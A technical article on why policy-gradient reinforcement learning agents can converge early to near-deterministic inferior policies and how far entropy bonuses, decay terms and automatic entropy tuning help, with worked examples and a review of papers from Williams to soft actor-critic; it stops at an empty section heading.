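# Early plateaus in policy-gradient learning without an entropy bonus, and how far entropy regularisation prevents them

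## How a policy-gradient agent learns, and why it can stop improving early

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the agent's behaviour directly, making actions that led to high reward more probable and actions that led to low reward less probable. Researchers have used them on video games, robots and communication networks, and they are now a standard way to train language models to reason.

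A policy-gradient agent makes rewarded actions more probable, so it can end up choosing the same few actions almost every time before it has found the best ones. Its reward then stops rising because it rarely tries anything else. Researchers have reported this problem since around 1990. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that gives a policy a higher score for spreading its choices more evenly across actions. Researchers still disagree about how well the bonus works and on which tasks.

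### From reward to update

At each step the agent observes a state s (such as a board position or the joint angles of a robot), picks an action a and receives a numerical reward r. The return is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, usually discounted so that a reward k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting the policy's parameters to increase the expected return.

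An agent that chooses from a list of actions normally has a softmax policy. Each action in each state has a number called its logit, θ, and the action's probability is proportional to e^θ. Logits of 2 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the policy is a neural network, the network computes the logits from the state, and training adjusts the network's weights. A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, though it can come very close. When the action is a continuous quantity such as a motor torque, a Gaussian policy is more common. The network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve. The standard deviation sets how widely the agent experiments.

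The policy gradient is the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return J rises fastest. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proves the theorem behind it, which in its usual form reads

∇J ∝ E[ Q(s,a) ∇ ln π(a|s) ].

Here Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes that action more probable. Each action therefore changes the policy in proportion to how well it turns out. The formula does not require a model of the environment, so the agent can estimate the gradient by acting, recording what happened and averaging.

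REINFORCE, the earliest algorithm of this kind, works this way. The agent plays through an episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action to get the return G, and makes the update θ ← θ + ηG ∇ ln π(a|s), where η is the step size. This update uses the sampled gradient, an estimate computed from the actions the agent took. An estimate from a single episode is a very noisy substitute for the exact gradient, which is the true gradient of expected return and can be computed only with complete knowledge of the environment.

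Subtracting a baseline from the return, usually an estimate of the average return from that state, removes some of the noise. Suppose one action always returns 10 and another always returns 11. Plain REINFORCE makes whichever action the agent took more probable, because both returns are positive, and the better action gains on the other only on average over many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, the first action gets −0.5 and the second +0.5, so sampling the first makes it less probable and sampling the second makes it more probable. Because the probabilities in a state sum to one, the baseline's contributions from the different actions cancel, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. Subtracting the policy's true average return V(s) gives the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Most modern algorithms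 use an estimate of the advantage in place of G.

For a softmax policy the exact gradient takes a simple form, which *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes out. Up to a constant, the push on the logit of action a in state s is

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a),

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits the state. The middle factor is where the trouble starts. A logit moves in proportion to how probable its action already is, so an excellent action that the policy hardly ever takes gets hardly any push.

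If a policy chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and their probabilities are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, its average reward is 0.455. The best action has the largest advantage, 0.545 against 0.445 for the second-best. But the gradient for each action's logit is its advantage multiplied by its probability, which gives 0.027 for the best action and 0.200 for the second-best. The policy therefore begins by shifting towards the second-best action, whose logit rises about seven times as fast as the best action's, even though this calculation contains no noise.

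Many of the later experiments use a refinement of the basic method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO makes several updates from each batch of experience, which reduces the data it needs but risks moving the policy too far on the basis of old samples. The algorithm therefore tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the agent collected the batch. Once that ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. For a good action, this happens at a probability of 0.6 if it started at 0.5, and at 0.012 if it started at 0.01. This "clipping" removes the incentive to go further, but the ratio can still drift outside the band, so the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and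 Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating clipping as a hard limit on the policy's movement.

Clipping raised scores substantially when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping to the 0.8-to-1.2 band and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. Neither version used an entropy bonus, which is an optional part of PPO's full objective.

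### Entropy, and two ways to reward it

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are. For discrete actions the formula is H = −Σ π ln π, summed over the actions in a state, and the unit is the nat. Two equally probable actions have an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 the figure is 0.056, and a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action, has an entropy of zero. (Gaussian policies behave a little differently. Their entropy depends only on the standard deviation and has no floor: it is 1.42 nats for a standard deviation of 1 and −0.88 for 0.1, so "near zero" means nothing special there.)

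Premature determinism occurs when a policy puts nearly all its probability on some actions before the agent has properly tried better ones. Bista (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that once the policy has narrowed, the agent keeps reinforcing its early choices, even if better actions exist. Language-model researchers usually call this entropy collapse.

Entropy regularisation adds entropy to the objective, in one of two forms that are easy to confuse. In the first, the algorithm adds β times the policy's entropy at each state the agent visits, where β is the entropy coefficient (often written τ or α). The extra gradient from a state only spreads probability more evenly across the actions in that state. PPO's optional entropy term takes this form.

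In the second form, entropy counts as reward. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, write the reward at each step as r + βH, so the return includes the policy's entropy at all later steps. An action can then look good because it leads to a state with many options. Suppose one corridor ends in a room with a single possible action, and another in a room with four equally good actions, among which the policy chooses evenly. The second room has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39 nats, which is worth 0.14 of reward at β = 0.1. If the corridor to that room gives 0.1 less reward, the agent still prefers it under the second form, but not under the first.

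Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the first form "naive" and the second "proper", because only the second is the gradient of a well-defined total. They compared the two on Atari video games, with β = 0.01 and 320 million frames of play. When they switched a well-tuned agent from the first form to the second without retuning it, scores stayed the same or possibly rose a little.

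Their experiments also revealed a side effect of the entropy bonus. The entropy of a discrete policy is never negative, so counting it as reward gives the agent a little extra for each additional step, which favours long episodes. They tested this with Q-learning, which learns the values of actions instead of learning a policy directly. A version with the entropy bonus did slightly better than the standard algorithm, but an otherwise identical version with a constant that removed the extra per-step reward did worse. At least some of the apparent benefit of entropy in that test may therefore come from the incentive to prolong episodes.

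Both forms require choosing β. Bista gives the usual advice that if β is too large, the policy stays too random to exploit what it has learned, and if β is too small, the policy can still collapse.

### Two actions, worked through

An agent has one state and two actions. The better action pays Δ more than the worse one. Let θ now stand for the difference between their logits, so that the probability of the better action is p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is the worse action's reward plus pΔ, and the slope of σ is p(1 − p), which gives

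reward gradient = p(1 − p)Δ.

REINFORCE estimates the same expression by sampling. With probability p, the agent takes the better action, receives reward r₁, and changes θ by an amount proportional to (1 − p)r₁. Otherwise, it takes the worse action, receives reward r₂, and changes θ by an amount proportional to −p·r₂, with the same constant of proportionality. Weighted by the probability of each action, the average change is proportional to p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

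At p = 0.5 the gradient is 0.25Δ. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0099Δ, about 25 times smaller, and at p = 0.001 it is 250 times smaller. So when a policy gives the better action almost no probability, the gradient towards that action is very small, even if the gap in reward is large.

With Δ = 1, a reward of 0 for the worse action, a step size of η = 0.1 and the exact gradient, the agent takes about 1,080 updates to climb from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, and about 10,100 from p = 0.001. The number of updates is roughly 1/(ηΔp), where p is the starting probability, so an agent that starts with a probability ten times smaller takes nearly ten times as long.

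The climb is also very uneven. Starting from 0.01, p reaches only 0.02 after 500 updates and 0.07 after 900. It then rises to 0.5 over the next 180 updates and to 0.9 after another 130 or so. Since the expected reward here equals p, the reward curve looks flat for most of the run and then rises suddenly. A run limited to 500 updates would appear to have plateaued, even though the policy was improving the whole time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a one-state simulation in which the policy spent about 8 million iterations near such a corner, with nearly all its probability on one inferior action.

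An agent that learns from samples can also miss the better action entirely. At p = 0.001, about nine in ten batches of 100 actions don't include it. Every reward in such a batch is the same, so if the baseline is the batch average, every advantage is zero and so is the update.

Now add the bonus. The slope of entropy with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which is just −θ, so

entropy gradient = −θp(1 − p),

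and with coefficient β the total is

p(1 − p)(Δ − βθ).

With only one state and one step, the two forms of entropy regularisation give the same result. When the policy favours the worse action, θ is negative and the bonus strengthens the gradient towards the better action. The table below gives the number of exact-gradient updates needed to reach p = 0.5, again with Δ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, and the value at which p settles.

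| Entropy coefficient | From p = 0.01 | From p = 0.001 | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,080 | about 10,100 | approaches 1 |
| β = 0.1 | about 810 | about 6,400 | 0.99995 |
| β = 0.5 | about 415 | about 2,650 | 0.88 |

The entropy bonus helps, but only modestly, because its gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the reward gradient and so also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.001, θ is −6.9, and a bonus with coefficient 0.1 makes the total gradient only 1.7 times as large as without it, which is still very small.

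The bonus is better at keeping a policy out of the corner than at getting it out. If a policy starts at p = 0.5 and a faulty estimate makes the worse action look better by 1 for 1,000 updates, p falls to about 0.011 without a bonus. Once the estimate is right again, the policy needs another 1,000 updates to return to 0.5. With β = 0.5, p stops falling at 0.12, where the entropy term exactly balances the false signal, and recovery takes about 75 updates. A bonus of β = 0.1 protects much less. Its balance point is p = 0.00005, so p still drops to 0.016 within the 1,000 updates, and recovery takes around 530. The protection therefore depends on how large β is relative to the error, and nobody knows the size of the error in advance.

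The entropy bonus also keeps the policy from always taking the better action, because the total gradient vanishes at θ = Δ/β and the policy settles there. For β = 0.5 that means p = 0.88, so the agent gives up 12% of the available gain for as long as the bonus stays on. The same holds for any number of actions. In the paper on soft Q-learning, Schulman and colleagues derive that the best policy under a standard entropy bonus has probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). Starting with a large β and shrinking it during training, as Ahmed and colleagues did in one of their experiments, can reduce this loss, but it also reduces the protection.

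The resting point depends only on the ratio Δ/β, so a β that works well on one task may not suit another. With a β of 0.1, the agent almost never takes the worse action when the gap between actions is 1, but takes it 27% of the time when the gap is 0.1. A single game can easily contain both kinds of state, and a fixed β applies to all of them.

### Telling an early plateau from a finished run

In a training log, a plateau from premature determinism typically appears as a flat reward curve with near-zero entropy and a small gradient. Ahmed and colleagues found a negligible gradient around a nearly deterministic, inferior policy in a small grid world, even though they computed the gradient exactly. For language models, the practical guide *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) lists typical warning signs, including entropy falling from 0.4 to below 0.05, the spread of rewards within a batch going to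 zero, and the model producing identical outputs.

Successful training looks much the same as an early plateau. In the two-action example, policies at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99 have the same entropy (0.056 nats) and the same reward gradient (0.0099), though the first has almost completely failed and the second is nearly done. Only the reward level distinguishes them, and it is useful only if you know what level was achievable.

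In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish "natural convergence" from "algorithm-induced premature convergence", where training stops making useful progress although a different algorithm could reach a better solution. They note that a low-entropy policy may be confidently correct and a high-entropy one may be producing varied but poor outputs, so they treat entropy as a diagnostic and avoid the term "entropy collapse". Their definition of premature convergence seems right but is demanding to apply, because it requires a comparison with a run that may not exist.

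*Long-MDR* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long research tasks, uses a rule of thumb that can be checked during training. Because entropy falls naturally as a policy improves, the training procedure counts a fall as collapse only if it is sustained and the reward has also levelled off. This avoids flagging a policy that is still improving, but it can still flag one that has levelled off because it has nothing left to learn.

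What the procedure does next is more informative. It goes back to an earlier checkpoint and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, until the reward reaches a new plateau. If the new plateau is higher, the old one was premature. If it is no higher, the question stays open, because the second run may have got stuck as well. (A higher one does not show that the bonus was responsible either, given that the learning rate changed at the same time.)

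A gradient can also be small because of how answers are scored, which has little to do with a narrow policy. Some algorithms for language models score each answer against other answers to the same question. If all of them are right, or all of them are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *What Broke & Why* calls this "advantage collapse" and attributes the crash in gradient size to it rather than to entropy collapse. Its suggested fixes include filtering out questions that are too easy or too hard.

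## First reports of premature determinism, and the spread of the entropy bonus (1986–2018)

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), the article from which most later work takes REINFORCE, also describes how the algorithm can settle on the wrong action. It brought together results Williams had been publishing since 1986 on networks of units that choose their outputs at random. His main theorem is that the average REINFORCE update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. The theorem doesn't establish where the learner ends up, which Williams called a major limitation, and he used simulations and a few simple cases to find out.

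### Settling on one action

The simplest case has two actions and one adjustable number p, the probability of the better action. After each choice, p changes by

ρ · r · (y − p),

where ρ is the step size, r is the reward, and y is 1 if the agent took the better action and 0 if it took the worse one. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, this is a rule called linear reward-inaction, from the older theory of learning automata. A reward makes the action just taken more probable, and no reward leaves p alone.

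On average this rule always moves p towards the better action, but the learner eventually takes the same action every time, and there is some probability that it is the worse one. Williams compared this to a biased random walk between absorbing barriers. Suppose a walker steps right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and stops when it reaches a barrier at either end. If it starts five steps from each barrier, it finishes at the left one 11.6% of the time. If it starts ten steps from each, the figure is 1.7%.

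The learner only approaches its barriers, p = 0 and p = 1, but the effect is the same. Suppose the better action always gives a reward of 1, the worse one always gives 0.8, and the learner starts at p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.5. Each time it takes the worse action, p falls by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.18 and so on. The chance that it never tries the better action is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.82 × …, or about 0.22. With a step size of 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. The true failure rates are higher, because some learners try the better action a few times and still end up with the worse one. Smaller steps, like more distant barriers, make failure rarer but also make learning slower.

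Part of the trouble here is the missing baseline. Williams pointed out that any baseline between the two payoffs removes the problem in this example, because every sample then moves p the right way. That guarantee depends on fixed payoffs, though. If the better action pays 1 on 60% of tries and the worse one pays 1 on 50%, and both otherwise pay nothing, a baseline of 0.55 still lets a lucky payoff strengthen the worse action. (Research since 2020 has analysed the role of baselines in much more detail.)

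For REINFORCE in general, Williams only conjectured that the algorithm would usually converge to a local maximum of expected reward. He thought the probability of it converging to some other point, where behaviour is deterministic, was "typically comfortably small" and depended on the baseline. Learning could therefore end at a poor local maximum, or at a deterministic policy that isn't even a local maximum.

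### When a Gaussian search narrows too soon

Williams found the second kind of failure in a unit that draws a number y from a bell curve and adjusts both the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. With the step sizes he suggested, the updates are

change in μ = α(r − b)(y − μ)

change in σ = α(r − b)[(y − μ)² − σ²]/σ,

where b is the baseline and α is a small constant. When a sample beats the baseline, the mean moves towards it. The spread shrinks if the sample lay within one standard deviation of the mean and grows if it lay further out. When a sample falls short of the baseline, both changes reverse.

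Samples are about twice as likely to fall within one standard deviation of the mean as outside it, so once the mean sits on top of a hill, the spread narrows and the search sensibly closes in on the peak. But if rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, no sample counts as bad. In his simulations, the spread could then shrink to zero before the mean reached the top of any hill.

This can happen even when the reward is constant. Suppose r = 1 everywhere, α = 0.1 and b = 0. Each sample then multiplies σ by 0.9 + 0.1z², where z is the sample's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The average of that factor is exactly 1, so the expected value of σ never changes. But a long product of such factors almost always shrinks, because many modest reductions outweigh the occasional large increase. Here σ typically halves about every 84 samples, although the reward contains no information.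 The mean moves in steps proportional to σ, so it also comes to rest. With b = 1, every update would be zero and σ would not change.

Williams also discussed a 1990 alternative by Vijaykumar Gullapalli, which set the spread σ from the reward instead of learning it by gradient. For rewards between 0 and 1, Gullapalli made σ proportional to 1 − r, so the search stayed wide while results were poor and narrowed as they improved. This requires a reward scale on which 1 means success, but it prevents the search from narrowing while it is failing.

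### The first entropy term

The entropy bonus came out of work on function optimisation. In this setting, a network produces a string of bits, a function scores it, and the aim is to find the highest-scoring string. There are no states and no sequence of decisions. Williams and Peng (1989), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms As Function Optimizers*, tried variants of REINFORCE on several functions from David Ackley's 1987 doctoral thesis, and some of their results compared favourably with Ackley's best.

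Two years later, Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, returned to Ackley's functions with a larger set of variants. Several performed about as well as the best of Ackley's methods on a number of the tasks. One, REINFORCE/MENT, added an entropy term to the reward and did especially well on the more hierarchically organised tasks.

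Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards*, write the modified reward for an output a as

r(a) − β ln π(a).

A rare output therefore gets a larger reward than a common one with the same score. A string the network produces once in a thousand tries gets an extra 6.9β, and one it produces half the time gets an extra 0.69β. Averaged over all outputs, the extra reward is β times the entropy.

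Neither the 1991 abstract nor Williams's summary a year later gives scores, so they don't show how large the advantage was. The summary is also more cautious than the abstract, saying that the entropy term helped "certain network architectures" on tasks where some hierarchical organisation of the search was desirable.

The result probably depended on the architecture because the architecture limits which distributions over strings the network can represent. Suppose the two best strings are ten zeros and ten ones. Ten independent units can produce both only if each outputs 0 or 1 at random, and then they produce one of the two good strings about once in 500 tries. If the first unit's output feeds the others, the network can produce only these two strings, picking between them at random, so it keeps some entropy without wasting samples. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the abstract's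 description of REINFORCE/MENT as a method for "nontrivial networks".

An entropy term wasn't the only early remedy. Likas, Blekas and Stafylopatis (1996), in *Parallel Recombinative Reinforcement Learning*, attribute a different one to the 1989 paper. It subtracts a small multiple of each weight at every step:

change in w = α(r − r̄)(y − p) − δw,

where r̄ is a running average of past rewards and δ lies between 0 and 1. For a unit whose only parameter is its logit w, this pulls p back towards 0.5.

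Likas and colleagues used the decay term in a search that ran many REINFORCE learners in parallel and recombined them as a genetic algorithm does. Without it, the probabilities drifted to 0 or 1 and the whole population kept sampling the same point. Every reward then equalled the running average, so r − r̄ was zero and learning stopped. They attributed the drift to both the recombination and the REINFORCE updates. With the decay term, the search kept producing new points.

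Decay and entropy both pull the logit towards zero, but for two actions, the entropy gradient, −βθp(1 − p), fades near the corner, while the decay term, −δθ, grows as the logit moves further from zero. At p = 0.001 and with equal coefficients, decay pulls about 1,000 times as hard. In theory, this makes decay much better at getting a policy out of a corner. But it pulls just as hard on a policy that has correctly settled on the best action, and it never lets the search converge. Most later work adopted the entropy term instead.

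### The bonus becomes a default

The entropy bonus reached a wide audience in deep reinforcement learning through an algorithm called asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 16 copies of an agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and let all of them update one shared network. The network has two outputs, a policy and an estimate V of the expected return. After every five actions, or at the end of an episode, a copy adds up its gradients

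∇ ln π(a|s) (R − V(s)) + β∇H(π(·|s)),

where R is the reward over the next few steps plus the estimated return from there on. The second term rewards entropy only in the states that the agent visits, so this is the "naive" form of entropy regularisation.

Mnih and colleagues reported that the term improved exploration by "discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". They credited the idea to Williams and Peng, who they said had found it particularly helpful on "tasks requiring hierarchical behavior". That stretches the earlier result somewhat, because Ackley's functions involve a single choice of bit string and no behaviour over time. Success on them is weak evidence that the term would help in a video game that lasts thousands of steps. The entropy terms also differ when there is more than one step. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap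 Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, identify the 1991 objective with entropy counted over the whole return, without discounting.

After four days of training on 16 processor cores, the best version of A3C averaged 623% of human performance across 57 Atari games, against 464% for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Its median was slightly lower, at 113% against 128%. A researcher who copied the algorithm would naturally copy the entropy term too.

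PPO followed a year later with an optional entropy term "to ensure sufficient exploration", which Schulman and colleagues justified by pointing to Williams's 1992 article and A3C. The two papers used these coefficients:

| Algorithm | Tasks | Entropy coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | Atari games and a car-racing simulator | 0.01 |
| A3C | Continuous control in the MuJoCo physics simulator | 0.0001 |
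| PPO | Atari games | 0.01 |
| PPO | Continuous control in MuJoCo | 0 |
| PPO | Simulated humanoids in Roboschool | None listed; the spread follows a fixed schedule |

A coefficient of 0.01 is small. An Atari game has at most 18 joystick actions, so a policy's entropy can't exceed ln 18, or 2.89 nats, and the bonus at any step is at most 0.029. In the two-action example from the previous section, if the gap between the actions were 0.1, an agent with this coefficient would take the worse action only about once in 22,000 tries. A bonus this small mainly affects choices between nearly equal actions.

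The A3C coefficient for continuous control is a hundred times smaller, but the two coefficients aren't directly comparable. The entropy of a Gaussian policy falls by 0.69 nats per action dimension each time the spread halves, however narrow it already is. The incentive to widen the spread therefore doesn't fade as the policy narrows, whereas for a softmax policy it does. The incentive is still tiny, since at a coefficient of 0.0001, halving the spread reduces the bonus by 0.00007 of reward per action dimension.

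For the Roboschool humanoids, which had to run, steer and get up again while cubes flew at them, Schulman and colleagues steadily lowered the logarithm of the policy's standard deviation from −0.7 to −1.6. The standard deviation therefore fell from 0.50 to 0.20 regardless of the reward. Because such a schedule fixes the policy's entropy, an entropy bonus would have no effect. The schedule prevents a sudden collapse, but it also narrows the policy at the set rate even if the policy hasn't learned anything yet.

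Neither paper reports a comparison with the bonus switched off. Mnih and colleagues tested 50 learning rates and starting points on each of five Atari games, compared three optimisers, and varied the number of parallel copies from 1 to 16. For the Atari benchmark, they tuned the learning rate and the limit on gradient size, then kept all settings fixed. They give no figures to support their statement about premature convergence. Parallel copies that visit different parts of a game also add variety, so it is harder to estimate how much the entropy term contributed. The PPO paper's clipping tests, described earlier, used no bonus.

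On MuJoCo, PPO beat the earlier methods on almost all of the seven tasks without an entropy bonus. It might have done even better with one, but premature determinism evidently didn't stop PPO from learning there.

The Atari scores contain some evidence in the other direction, that a bonus is not enough. On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, A3C scored 0.1 after one day of training and still 0.1 after four. PPO scored 32.5 with the same coefficient. On Kangaroo, A3C went from 106 points to 94 over the same period, and PPO reached 9,929. The two papers measured scores differently, but not in a way that could plausibly explain gaps this large. Something other than the coefficient must account for them. Because neither paper reports the policies' entropy, it isn't clear whether A3C had become deterministic on these games or had kept acting at random without finding any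 reward. (Proper benchmark comparisons came later, from 2019.)

### A test with the bonus switched off

One paper from this period reported such a test. Nachum and colleagues trained REINFORCE agents on six small programming-like tasks, such as copying a sequence of characters, reversing it, or adding two numbers digit by digit. An agent read one character at a time and had to write the right output. It received its total reward only when the episode ended, and a wrong character ended the episode early. In the binary search task, the agent had to find a number in a sorted list in as few steps as possible.

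They tried four entropy coefficients, including zero. For each coefficient, they did 60 training runs per task, covering every combination of three learning rates, four limits on gradient size and five random restarts. The table shows how many of the 60 runs solved each task.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 51 | 53 | 54 | 2 |
| Remove duplicates | 41 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
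| Copy forwards, backwards, forwards | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Reverse | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Add two numbers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Binary search | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All tasks | 92 | 97 | 109 | 8 |

The bonus raised the share of successful runs slightly, from 26% without it to 30% at the best overall coefficient. On the two easy tasks, the improvement was three runs out of 60, which could easily be luck. The most convincing result was on the repeated copying task, where seven runs succeeded with a coefficient of 0.01 and none without a bonus. For addition and binary search, the only evidence for the bonus is one successful run each.

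The best coefficient also depended on the task. Reversal worked best at 0.1, but at that setting successes on copying fell from 54 to 2.

Most runs on the four harder tasks failed even with the bonus, and Nachum and colleagues found that longer training didn't help. They thought this was because entropy encourages undirected exploration. In a task that needs a long sequence of correct actions, one wrong random action can spoil the whole attempt. Their method, UREX, replaces the entropy term with extra weight on sampled action sequences whose reward is high relative to their probability under the current policy. UREX solved addition in 18 of 60 runs and binary search in 12, but it solved plain copying in only 45, fewer than the entropy bonus did.

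They were promoting their own method, but they tested the entropy bonus with several coefficients and UREX with only one setting, so the comparison is hard to dismiss as unfair to the bonus. The paper doesn't report how the policies' entropy changed, so it's unclear why the other runs failed. Some may have become deterministic too early, and others may never have come across a sequence worth learning.

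In their 2017 follow-up paper, Nachum and colleagues write that entropy regularisation helps prevent early convergence to inferior policies, "as has been confirmed in practice", and cite A3C and their own earlier work. The A3C paper contains no comparison that could confirm this, so the only cited evidence is the table above, from their earlier work. In the new experiments they searched over entropy coefficients from 0.005 upwards and didn't include zero, so they tuned the bonus without testing whether it was needed.

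### Automatic tuning in soft actor-critic

Tuning β remained a nuisance. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control that learns from stored experience and counts entropy as part of the return, addressed this by setting β automatically. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) points out that the right amount of entropy differs between tasks and changes during training as the policy improves.

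The solution is to fix a target for the entropy and adjust β to meet it. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the algorithm lowers

J(β) = E[−β(ln π(a|s) + H_target)].

The slope of this expression with respect to β is the policy's current entropy minus the target. If the policy is too narrow, the slope is negative and β rises, which gives entropy more weight. If the policy is more random than it needs to be, β falls. β is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that average entropy must be at least the target. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) calls this automatic adjustment a key advance in recent maximum-entropy methods.

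A fixed entropy bonus does little for a policy that has already become nearly deterministic. An automatically tuned coefficient addresses this by growing for as long as entropy stays below the target, which strengthens the incentive to vary actions.

The user still has to choose the target, usually minus the number of action dimensions, so a robot arm with seven motors gets a target of −7 nats. In one dimension, −1 nat is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval 0.37 wide. If actions can run from −1 to 1, that interval covers about 18% of the range, which is a moderate amount of randomness.

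The rule takes no account of the reward, and it depends on the units of the action. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) gives the example of an action that ranges from −0.005 to 0.005. Even a uniformly random policy then has an entropy of ln 0.01, or −4.6 nats, so it can never reach a target of −1. The coefficient would grow without limit and the reward would stop mattering, although rescaling the action to run from −1 to 1 would avoid the problem.

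Meeting the target doesn't rule out premature determinism either. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* constrains only the average entropy, so entropy can differ between states. This is useful when some states need precise actions and others don't, but a policy can also become nearly deterministic too early in a few important states and still meet the target by acting more randomly elsewhere.

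## Flat regions of the objective, and plateaus with a different cause (2018–2019)

For years, the standard explanation of the entropy bonus was that it improves exploration. In 2019, Ahmed and colleagues argued that this explanation is incomplete. A policy-gradient algorithm only climbs an objective, so an entropy term can help only by making the gradient estimates less noisy or by changing the shape of the objective.

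Earlier research had focused mostly on noise in the gradient estimates. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found that the gradient estimates of deep policy-gradient agents correlate poorly with the true gradient. But those agents still learned well. Ahmed and colleagues took this as a hint that noise might not be the main obstacle, and set out to study the shape of the objective.

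### Reading slope and curvature from random steps

The objective gives every setting of the policy's parameters a score, the expected return, so it resembles a landscape with the return as its height. The policies in question had hundreds of parameters, too many to draw. Ahmed and colleagues probed the landscape with random steps instead. From a parameter setting θ₀, they picked a random direction, took a step of length α forwards and another backwards, and recorded the two changes in the objective, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. If the landscape is roughly quadratic nearby, then

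Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = 2α × slope

Δ⁺ + Δ⁻ = α² × curvature,

both measured along that direction. Suppose α = 0.1, the forward step changes the return by −0.03 and the backward step by −0.05. The slope is 0.1 and the curvature is −8, so the point lies just below a sharp ridge.

They repeated this in about 1,000 directions per point. A point where every step lowers the reward is probably a local maximum. If no step changes the reward, the region is flat, and if the gain in one direction matches the loss in the opposite direction, the region is a plain slope.

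Random steps can miss uphill directions when there are few of them. On artificial functions with 10,000 parameters, only a few of which led uphill, the method missed the uphill directions, but so did a noisy gradient. The method is therefore better for judging whether a noisy learner is likely to get stuck than for judging whether an uphill direction exists.

### Getting stuck without any noise

The first experiment removed noise by computing the gradient exactly. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 5×5 grid and can move in four directions. Going right along the top row leads to the smaller of two rewards, and going down the left column leads to the larger. The grid is small enough for the gradient to take account of every path the agent could follow, however unlikely.

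About 25% of random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward. When Ahmed and colleagues counted entropy as part of the reward and shrank its coefficient during training, the figure fell to 0. The experiment involved no sampling, so the bonus must have helped by changing the objective.

Ahmed and colleagues found that the region around one of the poor solutions was very flat. The gradient was negligible, the curvature was slightly negative in every direction they tried, and no sampled step increased the objective. They also evaluated policies along the straight line in parameter space between this solution and a good one, and found a sharp valley in the objective between the two.

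A simplified version of the grid shows why the valley exists. If one policy always goes right and the other always goes down, the policy halfway between them goes right or down with equal probability. It reaches the smaller reward only if its first four moves are all to the right, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening, and it is equally unlikely to reach the larger one. Usually it moves into the middle of the grid and misses both.

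*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) explains a related cause of the flatness, using a different small problem. If a deterministic policy starts to deviate with a tiny probability ε at each step, a path with m deviations has a probability of about ε^m. The gradient reflects only changes proportional to ε, so paths with two or more deviations don't affect it. In the grid, reaching the larger reward takes four moves down in a row. If the policy moves down with probability 0.01 in each square of the left column, it completes that path once in 100 million tries, compared with once in 256 at a probability of 0.25.

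With entropy in the objective, many of the random steps away from the poor solution led uphill. Making the policy more random also turned the valley into a smooth path to the better region, and in some cases the path rose all the way. Ahmed and colleagues used their knowledge of where the good solution was to find that path, so its existence doesn't prove that a learner would follow it, and the drop from 25% to 0 is better evidence.

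"Stuck" here means stuck until the end of the run. Later proofs show that some softmax policies do eventually escape such regions, though very slowly. The grid has only 25 squares and was deliberately designed to trap the policy. The experiment therefore shows that an entropy bonus can help for reasons unrelated to noise or discovery, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Wider policies on simulated robots

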